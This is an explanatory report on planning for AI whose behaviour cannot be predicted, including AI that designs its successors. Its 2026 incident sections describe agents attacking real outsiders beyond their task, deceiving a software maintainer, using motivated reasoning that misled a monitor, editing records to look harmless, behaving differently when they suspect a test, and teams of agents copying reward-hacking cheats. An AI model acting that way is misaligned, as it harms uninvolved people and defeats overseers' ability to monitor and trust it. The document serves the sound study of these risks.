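# How societies can adapt to AI whose behaviour cannot be predicted, including AI that builds further AI

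## The planning problem

Preparing a society for advanced AI means deciding in advance which laws, budgets, institutions and defences a country should have when much more capable systems arrive. This work draws on AI safety research, flood defence and water supply planning, and older literature on controlling new technologies. Planners in all these fields work with incomplete knowledge, but the gaps are unusually wide for AI. A government has to commit money before anyone can tell it what the systems will do, when they will arrive, or what further AI they will build.

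A hypothetical finance ministry has £10 billion to spend over ten years on preparing the country for AI. Its advisers disagree about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One adviser says two years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds a similar view and expects AGI in two to three years, according to Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*. The other adviser says twenty years or more, and can cite the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), who named 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

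If the first adviser is right, the ministry should spend most of the money within eighteen months on things that work quickly, such as staff who can test new models, repairs to the software that runs hospitals and power stations, and emergency powers. Money saved for year seven will arrive too late. If the second is right, spending that fast buys defences against today's systems and leaves little for the ones that matter, while slow projects such as rebuilding the electricity grid or training a generation of inspectors become worth starting. An even split isn't obviously safe either, because five billion for each may be too little for a crash programme and still leave the slow projects half built. The ministry also can't wait for its advisers to agree, because leaving the money in the bank means acting as if the later date is right.

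### What the ministry does not know

The date is only part of the quarrel. Underneath it lie three separate unknowns.

One unknown is how a given system will behave once people put it to work. The system exists, or nearly does, so engineers can run it and observe its behaviour, but only in the situations they think to try.

Another is pace, both how fast the best systems improve and how fast their abilities spread to everyone else. The two can differ. Training GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by one estimate. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures, along with a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, whose training used more computing than GPT-3's. In *Recent AI progress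 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions and found that forecasters had lately underestimated how fast the best systems would improve.

The last unknown is what successors will be like. A successor is an AI system that an earlier AI system wholly or largely designed or trained. Nobody can test it today because it does not exist yet, and people may not be able to follow its designer's reasons.

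It helps to keep these questions separate, because money spent on one often does little to answer the others. With more testing staff, the ministry will learn about the behaviour of this year's models but almost nothing about how soon a criminal group will have something similar. The date AGI arrives can also be a poor guide to how much time the ministry will have to respond. If AGI arrives in two years, does roughly what its users ask, and stays expensive for a decade, the ministry will have a great deal to do and some time to do it. If it arrives in twenty years and starts designing better AI the same month, the country will have eighteen more years beforehand but may have less time between the first clear warning and the harm.

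Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined. OpenAI's charter, as Bernardi and colleagues quote it, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel more specifically about a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such differences in wording move forecasts by decades. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do any human task by 2047, but any human occupation only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. Planners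 do better to ask about the particular ability that would hurt the country, such as breaking into a power grid without expert help, than to ask about AGI.

Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is a later stage of the same development, and how much later is also disputed.

### Why this is not like throwing a die

Throwing a die carries ordinary risk. Nobody knows which face will come up, but everyone agrees on what can happen, how likely each face is, and what a win is worth. A ticket that pays £12 on a six is therefore worth 1/6 × £12 = £2 a throw on average, so it is a good buy at £1. Standard decision theory extends this to harder choices by using a table. The planner lists the possible acts down the side and the possible states of the world along the top, and writes the outcome in each cell. The planner then multiplies the value of each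 outcome by the probability of its state, adds up each row, and chooses the act with the highest total. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates the method with a roulette wheel, for which the table is easy to fill in.

Suppose a city has to decide whether to enlarge its reservoirs. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's water system, in which engineers calculated the combinations of warming and rainfall under which the existing reservoirs would meet demand in fewer than 95% of years. It is harder to estimate how likely those combinations are, because projections for a single region are very uncertain and even the size of the uncertainty is hard to measure.

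Suppose the enlargement costs $40 million and prevents $200 million of losses if the climate turns dry. It is then worth building if p, the probability of a dry climate, satisfies p × 200 > 40, or p > 0.2. Suppose also that one climate model gives a p of 0.1 and a rival gives 0.5. Their average is 0.3, which favours building, but taking that average assumes that the two models deserve equal trust, which their makers dispute. Repeated trials can't settle the dispute, as they could for a die, because the city gets only one climate.

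The ministry faces deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a situation where experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. All three problems apply here. The ministry's two advisers disagree about whether AI that helps with AI research will keep speeding it up or run into some bottleneck, and so they disagree about probabilities. Even with a perfect forecast, they would disagree about values, since one would give up years of medical progress for a small cut in the chance of catastrophe and the other would not. Helgeson adds that decision-makers may also not know which actions will still be open to them later, which matters a good deal for AI.

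A sceptic can fairly reply that whoever builds the reservoir is acting as though p were above 0.2, and might as well say so. Planners can still use numbers under deep uncertainty, but it is reckless to base a plan on a single number that half the people involved reject for good reasons. The threshold of 0.2 is useful partly because it shows how much of their disagreement matters to the decision.

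### Changing the AI, or changing everything around it

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of measures that the ministry could fund. Capability-modifying measures change which AI capabilities developers create or who gets them. For example, a company might decline to build a dangerous system, or train a model to refuse certain requests. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and changes the rest of society so that those capabilities do less harm.

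A government worried about cars could cap engine power or restrict who may buy one, which would be capability-modifying measures. It could also leave power and ownership alone and adapt to cars instead. Pedestrian deaths in Britain rose and later fell, and Bernardi and colleagues credit part of the fall to speed limits and safety campaigns. Their other road example is the airbag, which had to be invented first. Although it is part of the car, it is an adaptation because it doesn't make cars slower or less widely owned.

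Resilience is a society's capacity to adapt, including its capacity to absorb harm and recover. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as the ability to keep running a cycle of spotting and assessing risks, finding and assessing possible responses, putting the good ones in place and measuring whether they work. For road safety, this requires police who record crashes, engineers who can test remedies, and a parliament that will act on the results. Those people and habits make a country resilient even to hazards it has no plan for. Without them, it may cope badly with a new kind of vehicle even if it has plenty of airbags.

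The main reason to spend on adaptation is that the alternative, restricting AI capabilities and who can use them, is weak. As training gets cheaper, more small developers can produce a dangerous capability, and a rule that covers them all becomes impractical and intrusive. Users with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which make the model work) can often remove its safeguards for little money. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model trained without virology can't help a medical student learn the subject. Adaptation can act later, once a capability exists, by helping people avoid, defend against or remedy harm. The two approaches can also work together. Releasing a model in stages limits who has it at first, which is useful to planners mainly because it gives society more time to adapt.

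Climate policy has had a similar division for longer, between cutting emissions and adapting to the warming that happens anyway. An OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite puts adaptation at 27% of climate finance. The ministry should not copy the figure, but it shows that a field can spend substantially on both for years without settling on one.

### Two older arguments about control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society could steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could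 foresee the air pollution. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the dilemma is so common because a technology's effects show only once people have built it, sold it and arranged their lives around it, and those same steps make it hard to alter.

Collingridge proposed ways to keep control of technology despite his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with these remedies. The remedies are meant to preserve the ability to change course: keeping several technical options alive, preferring systems that tolerate error, watching for the point where dependence sets in, and favouring many small units over a few huge ones. For the ministry, this could mean paying hospitals to keep enough trained staff to run for a month without their AI supplier. Such spare capacity is expensive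 and looks wasteful in any year when nothing goes wrong.

AI systems that design their own successors worsen the trap Collingridge described. He could assume that what society learned from using a technology would still hold for next year's version. If a hospital's AI system designs its own replacement, the hospital will still depend on AI, but much of what it learned about the old system may not apply to the new one.

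In *Anticipation versus resilience*, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky separates anticipation, which tries to predict and prevent a danger before it does damage, from resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared. (Bernardi and colleagues define resilience more broadly, as a capacity to adapt that includes acting in advance.) His distinction would class banning a suspect drug as anticipation and a drug industry able to invent treatments for new diseases as resilience. Wildavsky thought anticipation was the better strategy only if the authorities knew what would happen, when, how and how much, and then acted on that knowledge.

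Nobody meets those conditions for AI, so on this argument much of the £10 billion should go on things that are useful whatever happens. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, list organisation, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. They stress wealth, citing Peter Huber's estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The same reasoning also counts against slowing AI down, because slower growth leaves less wealth to recover with.

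Wildavsky acknowledges, though, that organisations can hardly become resilient without experience of adversity. They have to be harmed, survive, and have time to learn. Societies can learn this way reasonably well from computer fraud, but not from a permanent loss of control over AI, because they would have no later chance to apply the lesson. For harms like that, a society has to rely on anticipation, even though these are the harms it is least able to foresee. Much of the disagreement over how to prepare for AI is about how many of the serious harms would leave a society able to recover and learn.

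### Machines that design machines

The worry about AI that builds further AI is older than most of the technology. In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. Good (1965) developed this into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. When AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next, the process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good wrote of the principles behind those later machines, "who am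 I to guess what principles they will devise?" In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) argued that each generation might arrive sooner than the last, until existing models of the future were useless for planning. He doubted that laws or confinement could prevent this, because competitors would continue regardless, but he thought people could still set the initial conditions.

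Good's argument shows that such a process could start, but not how much better each generation would be or how long it would take to build. If the gains shrank with each generation, there might be no explosion. He was also wrong about the timing, since he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. But the mechanism is no longer purely speculative. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, with AI already speeding up research. A ministry with a ten-year fund has to allow for the possibility that superintelligence will arrive before the fund ends.

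### The order of the work

The ministry should first find out what anyone can predict about the behaviour of a single system, and how much of that would carry over to a successor, because every later step depends on the answer. Then it can ask which forecasts of pace are reliable enough to budget on. For questions that remain in dispute, it needs a way to compare plans without agreed probabilities. It can then decide what to do between the first warning of a dangerous capability and its wide spread, and what to build to protect against harms that nobody foresaw. Some of this will prove wrong, so the ministry also needs to decide in advance which observations will make it change course.

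The hardest task is to remove from the finished plan every measure that works only while people can still understand and correct the AI. The remaining measures are the plan for a world in which a superintelligence builds further AGI. If too little remains, adaptation will not be enough, and the government has to choose between delay, restraint and deliberately transferring authority to AI systems.

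## How far the behaviour of one AI system can be predicted

Before the ministry pays for AI in hospitals and power stations, it will want to know what the systems will do there. Some researchers think nobody can predict this for a system smarter than its users. Their main arguments come from logic and computer science and are short enough for a planner to check. These arguments prove less than their conclusions suggest, but experiments in 2026 gave other reasons for caution.

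### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know the objectives. He argues by contradiction, assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove and deriving an absurdity:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
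2. That person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict it would do.
3. Someone who makes the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The step from 2 to 3 is open to doubt. Someone with a second copy of the system could predict its decisions by running the copy first, much as a weak chess player can predict a chess program's moves by running the same program on a laptop. The weak player hasn't become any cleverer. So the proof covers people who reason unaided, and leaves room for anyone who can run the system and watch. (Watching has limits too, since the copy must face the same situation as the original, and today's models choose their words partly at random.)

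Even if nobody can predict every decision an AI system makes, people may still be able to predict most of them, and the ones they miss may not matter. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the system and whoever is predicting it. That seems reasonable, but it isn't part of the proof.

AI systems can be unpredictable even if they are not superintelligent. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, to argue that a system less able than people overall could still surprise them with its plans if it searches through options that people handle badly. He also concludes that an AI that designs another AI must approve the new system without knowing exactly what it will do.

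Yampolskiy accepts that people can still use statistics to predict AI behaviour better than chance. An insurer can estimate roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and developers can estimate how often a model will fail in the same way. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method. The company takes past conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in tests on GPT-5 models the method correctly predicted whether failure rates would rise or fall 92% of the time.

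This kind of forecast assumes that users will ask for much the same things next year as they did last year. Sheahan (2026) warns in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only under the full range of real use, however much the developer has tested the model.

Rare failures are hard to exclude even when the tests resemble real use. If a model fails in none of n independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate might still be about one in a thousand, so a hospital service handling 20,000 requests a day could fail about 20 times daily. To show that failures happen less than once in a million requests, testers would need about three million clean runs.

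Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. Planners already accept this limit in aviation and medicine, where they ask how often things go wrong and how badly.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

People can sometimes predict where a system will end up without knowing how it will get there. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone, give a chess example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* An amateur can't predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human player, because that would take skill equal to Stockfish's. But the amateur can predict very confidently that Stockfish will win.

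An amateur playing chess against Stockfish can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine the result. The amateur can be confident because Stockfish has worked out more of the consequences of the rules. When it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the amateur has most likely missed something. If the program were stronger, the amateur could be more confident that it would win, even though its moves would be harder to predict.

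The forecast depends on knowing the program's goal. In one variant of chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. Someone who watched a very strong program without knowing which game it was playing could be sure it would win, but not whether it would keep its pieces or lose them all. A stronger program would be more certain to win, but the observer would still not know which ending to expect.

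Knowing a system's goal also does little to help predict its other effects. Stockfish will win, but nobody can predict how many pawns it will have left, because it gives up pawns whenever that helps it win. A ministry that asks an AI system to cut hospital waiting times may be right to expect shorter waits, but it can't tell from that goal alone what will happen to patients who are expensive to treat.

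Programmers gave the chess engine Stockfish its goal, and anyone can look it up. Today's general-purpose models acquire their tendencies in training, where developers reward some behaviours and discourage others. The developers then have to infer what the model has learned to aim at. Yampolskiy adds that in realistic cases people may know the intended goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better".

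Yampolskiy also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought people could predict a good deal about a world with superintelligence from its creators' values, which would shape what it did. This works only if the creators succeed in giving the system those values. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, used a firmer basis for prediction, which is that the laws of physics rule out some futures whatever anybody wants. Planners can use limits of this kind, such as the need of any AI system, however clever, for electricity and computers.

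### Proving that a program is harmless

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no general method would let a regulator inspect an AI system's program and certify it as harmless. The argument relies on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, which proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

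No procedure can always finish and correctly answer, for every program, whether that program will harm people. If such a procedure existed, we could use it to find out whether any program T stops on any input I. We would write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful if T stops. T would be sealed off from the world, so it could do no harm itself. The new program would then harm people exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would show whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program and input.

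Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that no single checker can handle every possible program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that people may still be able to build particular AI systems and prove them aligned, meaning that they do what people intend. For example, we can tell that a program that prints the date and stops is harmless without solving the halting problem. The paper recommends building systems that always halt, because a computer can then settle questions about their behaviour, including whether they are aligned. It adds that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

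A regulator could also use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects all the rest, including many harmless ones. The theorem does not rule this out, because it is about a checker that never approves an unsafe program and never rejects a safe one. The checker becomes less useful as it rejects more harmless programs, and the strictest version rejects everything.

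Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already prove things about restricted programs, for example in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence worth having, one that could help with epidemics or poverty, would be too general for those techniques. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and economics that their theorem doesn't establish. The practical question is how much useful work a system can do while remaining simple enough to check. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people run billions of unproven programs every day and are confident, for practical purposes, that they are safe, but doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

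A hospital can get some of the benefit of a proof by applying it to only a small part of the system. It could let a general-purpose model recommend drug doses but have a simple program control the pump, with a proof that the pump never exceeds a set maximum. The proof would hold whatever the model recommended, but a dose within the limit could still be wrong for the patient.

### What testers failed to foresee in 2026

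No such proof covers the general-purpose models on sale today, so developers and governments have to test them. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a hacking exercise in which AI agents, systems that act by themselves over many steps, had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the model. In the worst case Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

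AISI deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so 9 in 43 can't be taken as the rate for a product on sale. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also interfered with outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear beforehand that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

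This is close to the chess case. AISI knew the agents were trying to solve the exercise it had set, but it didn't foresee the means they would use, even though its job is to anticipate such things.

#### Saying one thing and doing another

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack, added as many as 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue from there. They ran each model 225 times, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

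Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run when given all 16. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs. (An operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where the model might be more likely to follow it.) Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, however, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

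Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was part of the simulation. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, but many real projects use one. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task, but they had no access to the training details that could confirm it.

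Anthropic reached a similar view of four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what a model believed from what the model said. Mythos 5 was much more likely to recognise single pieces of evidence from the incident as signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them to it without the rest of the task.

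The same reasoning misled an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when Anthropic gave it the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. A hospital that relies on an AI system's explanations could be misled in the same way.

#### Test results that don't transfer

Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before release but found no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It had also trained two versions of the model, one with extra tasks that rewarded stopping at legitimate obstacles. Anthropic chose the version without those tasks because staff found it more usable and its slightly worse scores on alignment tests were within the usual variation between training runs. The company now thinks leaving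 the tasks out was a mistake.

Both organisations later built simulations to measure how often models misbehave in situations like these. They tested four of the same models.

| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

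AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be by far the worst, but their results for Opus 5 differed. A ministry that read only AISI's results would think Opus 5 close to safe, while one that read only Anthropic's would expect serious trouble in almost a third of runs. The results differ partly because Anthropic used a broader definition, which included acts such as faking an identity. Its automated examiner was also actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic warns against taking its rates at face value, and it doesn't know how often the conditions that produced them arise in ordinary use.

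When a model never attempts an attack in tests, its reasons for holding back matter for predicting how later models will behave. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver harmful code in UK AISI's scenarios. GPT-5.5's reasoning for holding back was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might get past the obstacles. The rates for OpenAI's models are consistent with this, rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports a higher rate for GPT-6 Astra than for the two earlier models, from tests that AISI ran before the model's public release. Buyers therefore can't assume that a newer model is safer.

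Anthropic's models, by contrast, did better in testing after Mythos 5, but they also became better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and its released successors did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement depends on the models suspecting that they are being observed. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might behave better or worse when they are real.

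Chance also affects what a model does. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When the company reran the same model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Someone who saw only the original run would have thought the model more cautious than it was.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access and found no other case as severe as the four incidents, which involved seven runs in total. It found no sign in those incidents that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its task or hiding what it had done. AISI, however, described its agent editing earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged its code in public. The lack of apparent concealment in Anthropic's four cases was therefore not a reliable guide to how AISI's agent would behave.

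### One agent alone and many together

Most of these tests examined a single agent. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where each can read the others' work, and a team may behave quite differently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Vaid fixed the plan for each experiment in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. They were told not to write code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

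Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents with the same model and instructions who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated. When the record held only honest work, 4% did. If the ministry had tested one agent alone and assumed that failures were independent, it would have expected about one agent in a team of 16 to cheat. It should expect about 15 to cheat once the team has seen a cheat accepted.

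Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat themselves. One explanation is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and many cited the acceptance in their reasoning. Another is that the cheat shows them a method that works, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. Honest warnings in the team's chat helped much more. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

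Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated persistently in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Yet when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. It is therefore hard to predict even how long the habit of cheating will last.

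Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so this kind of contagion isn't inevitable. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3.6%. Vaid also cites other work in which a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. He planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the figures may not hold for teams of agents doing hospital paperwork. The ministry would have to test those agents working together.

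### What a planner may assume

| Question about a system | A planner may assume | A planner may not assume |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do next? | Some of its actions will be surprising, more so as it outstrips its users | A list of the actions people can think of is complete |
| What will it achieve? | A highly capable system will probably reach its goal, if people know the goal | The goal is the one its developers intended, or things outside the goal will be left intact |
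| How often will it fail? | Tests based on past use can show whether familiar failures are becoming more common | The rate will hold for new tasks, new tools or a different test |
| Can anyone prove it safe? | Engineers can prove specific properties of a simple system built for checking | Anyone can certify a general-purpose model as harmless |
| Can its own account be trusted? | Its answers show what it can recognise when asked | It will act on those answers, or its reasoning will reveal the danger to a monitor |
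| Does a clean test record mean safety? | Failures are probably uncommon in conditions like those of the test | It will behave the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Is the newer version safer? | Its behaviour may have changed in either direction | Results for the old version still apply |
| Will many copies behave like one? | Agents that see each other's work can pick up each other's faults | Failures in a team are independent, or rejecting a bad example stops it spreading |

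## When AI systems design their successors

Suppose the company that supplies the ministry's hospitals lets its AI system do more of the work of building its successor. The current system writes training data, proposes changes to the training method, runs the experiments and grades the results. People set the aims and approve the release. A year later, the new system does the same job for its own successor.

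New models can behave differently from old ones even when people design them, but the design team changes slowly. If a team has built four reliable models by careful methods, a ministry has some reason to trust the fifth. When an AI system does the designing, each release replaces the designer as well as the product, so the good record belongs to a previous designer. A fault in the designer can carry over to both its successor and the tests meant to catch it, because the same system made both. AI systems may also do research much faster than people, which leaves the company less time to notice faults.

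Even an AI system's measured ability may not predict how capable its successors will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) studied coding agents that edit their own code. Researchers had tended to keep the versions that scored best on programming tests, assuming that these would also be best at improving themselves, but the paper found that a version's score did not match its potential for further improvement. Programming skill is much easier to measure than honesty or caution, so planners should expect at least as much trouble predicting those traits in successors.

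### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

As Yampolskiy pointed out, an AI that designs a smarter successor has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do. In a 2015 technical report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this limit on prediction the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. (The abstract appears in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.) The designer can approve the successor only on general grounds, by showing that whatever it does will be acceptable. According to *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had grounds of this kind. They knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

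*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) formulated this as a problem in logic. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then approve others like themselves, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

In a simple version, agent A reasons in a formal system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. A acts only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. A now considers building B, which is faster and will find proofs that A never would, but which follows the same rule and uses the same T. It is hard to imagine a more reassuring successor. To approve B, though, A has to prove this statement in T:

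*For every action b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.*

A has to prove that T never proves anything false about safety. Logicians write □P for "T proves P", so A needs to prove □P → P for every P of the form "b is safe". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that T can prove □P → P only if T already proves P. So A can approve B only if T proves that every possible action is safe, and in that case A's safety rule would permit any action.

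The theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Kurt Gödel showed how to build such sentences. Suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is what L amounts to.
2. T can check its own proofs, so if T proves L, it also proves that it proves L. Together with step 1, this means that T proves P.
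3. T can follow steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
4. We supposed that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Joining this to step 3, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
5. That sentence is L, so T proves L, and by step 2 it proves P.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. One way round it is to let A reason in a stronger system, T plus an axiom that T's proofs are reliable. A can then approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can't approve another that uses T, so each generation has to reason in a weaker system than the last. A designer that starts with ten such axioms runs out after ten generations.

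Logicians have found better ways around this obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves built two endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and none reasons in a system weaker than a fixed minimum. The same paper explains that delegation is harder than approving a single action because the first agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement the second might make, when it can't even vouch for its own. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the obstacle also affects most standard models of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy, and offers two logics that avoid it.

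An obvious objection is that nobody builds AI this way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the field's recent successes came from statistical learning, and that a proof about the real world is no more reliable than the probabilities it assumes. Fallenstein and Soares accept that real systems are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but defend the work as the best available formal model of reasoning about a smarter successor.

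The Löbian obstacle is therefore a reason to discount one kind of assurance, though it doesn't show that an AI system can't design a safe successor. If the hospital supplier's system reports that its successor is safe because both reason in the same way, the ministry has learned very little, since the system can't establish that its own reasoning is sound.

### An automatic gate for updates

Companies that let AI improve AI use a gate instead of asking for such proofs. The gate, which might be a set of tests or a second model, accepts or rejects each proposed update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else if an update can be any program. The proof describes an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it,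 so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the gate or hiding how it works doesn't help.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a classical theorem, and it has the same loophole as the argument from the halting problem, since a gate can still avoid every bad update if it also rejects many good ones. The construction is useful mainly because milder versions of it occur in practice. One example is a model that behaves better when its input looks like a test, because its behaviour also depends on the gate.

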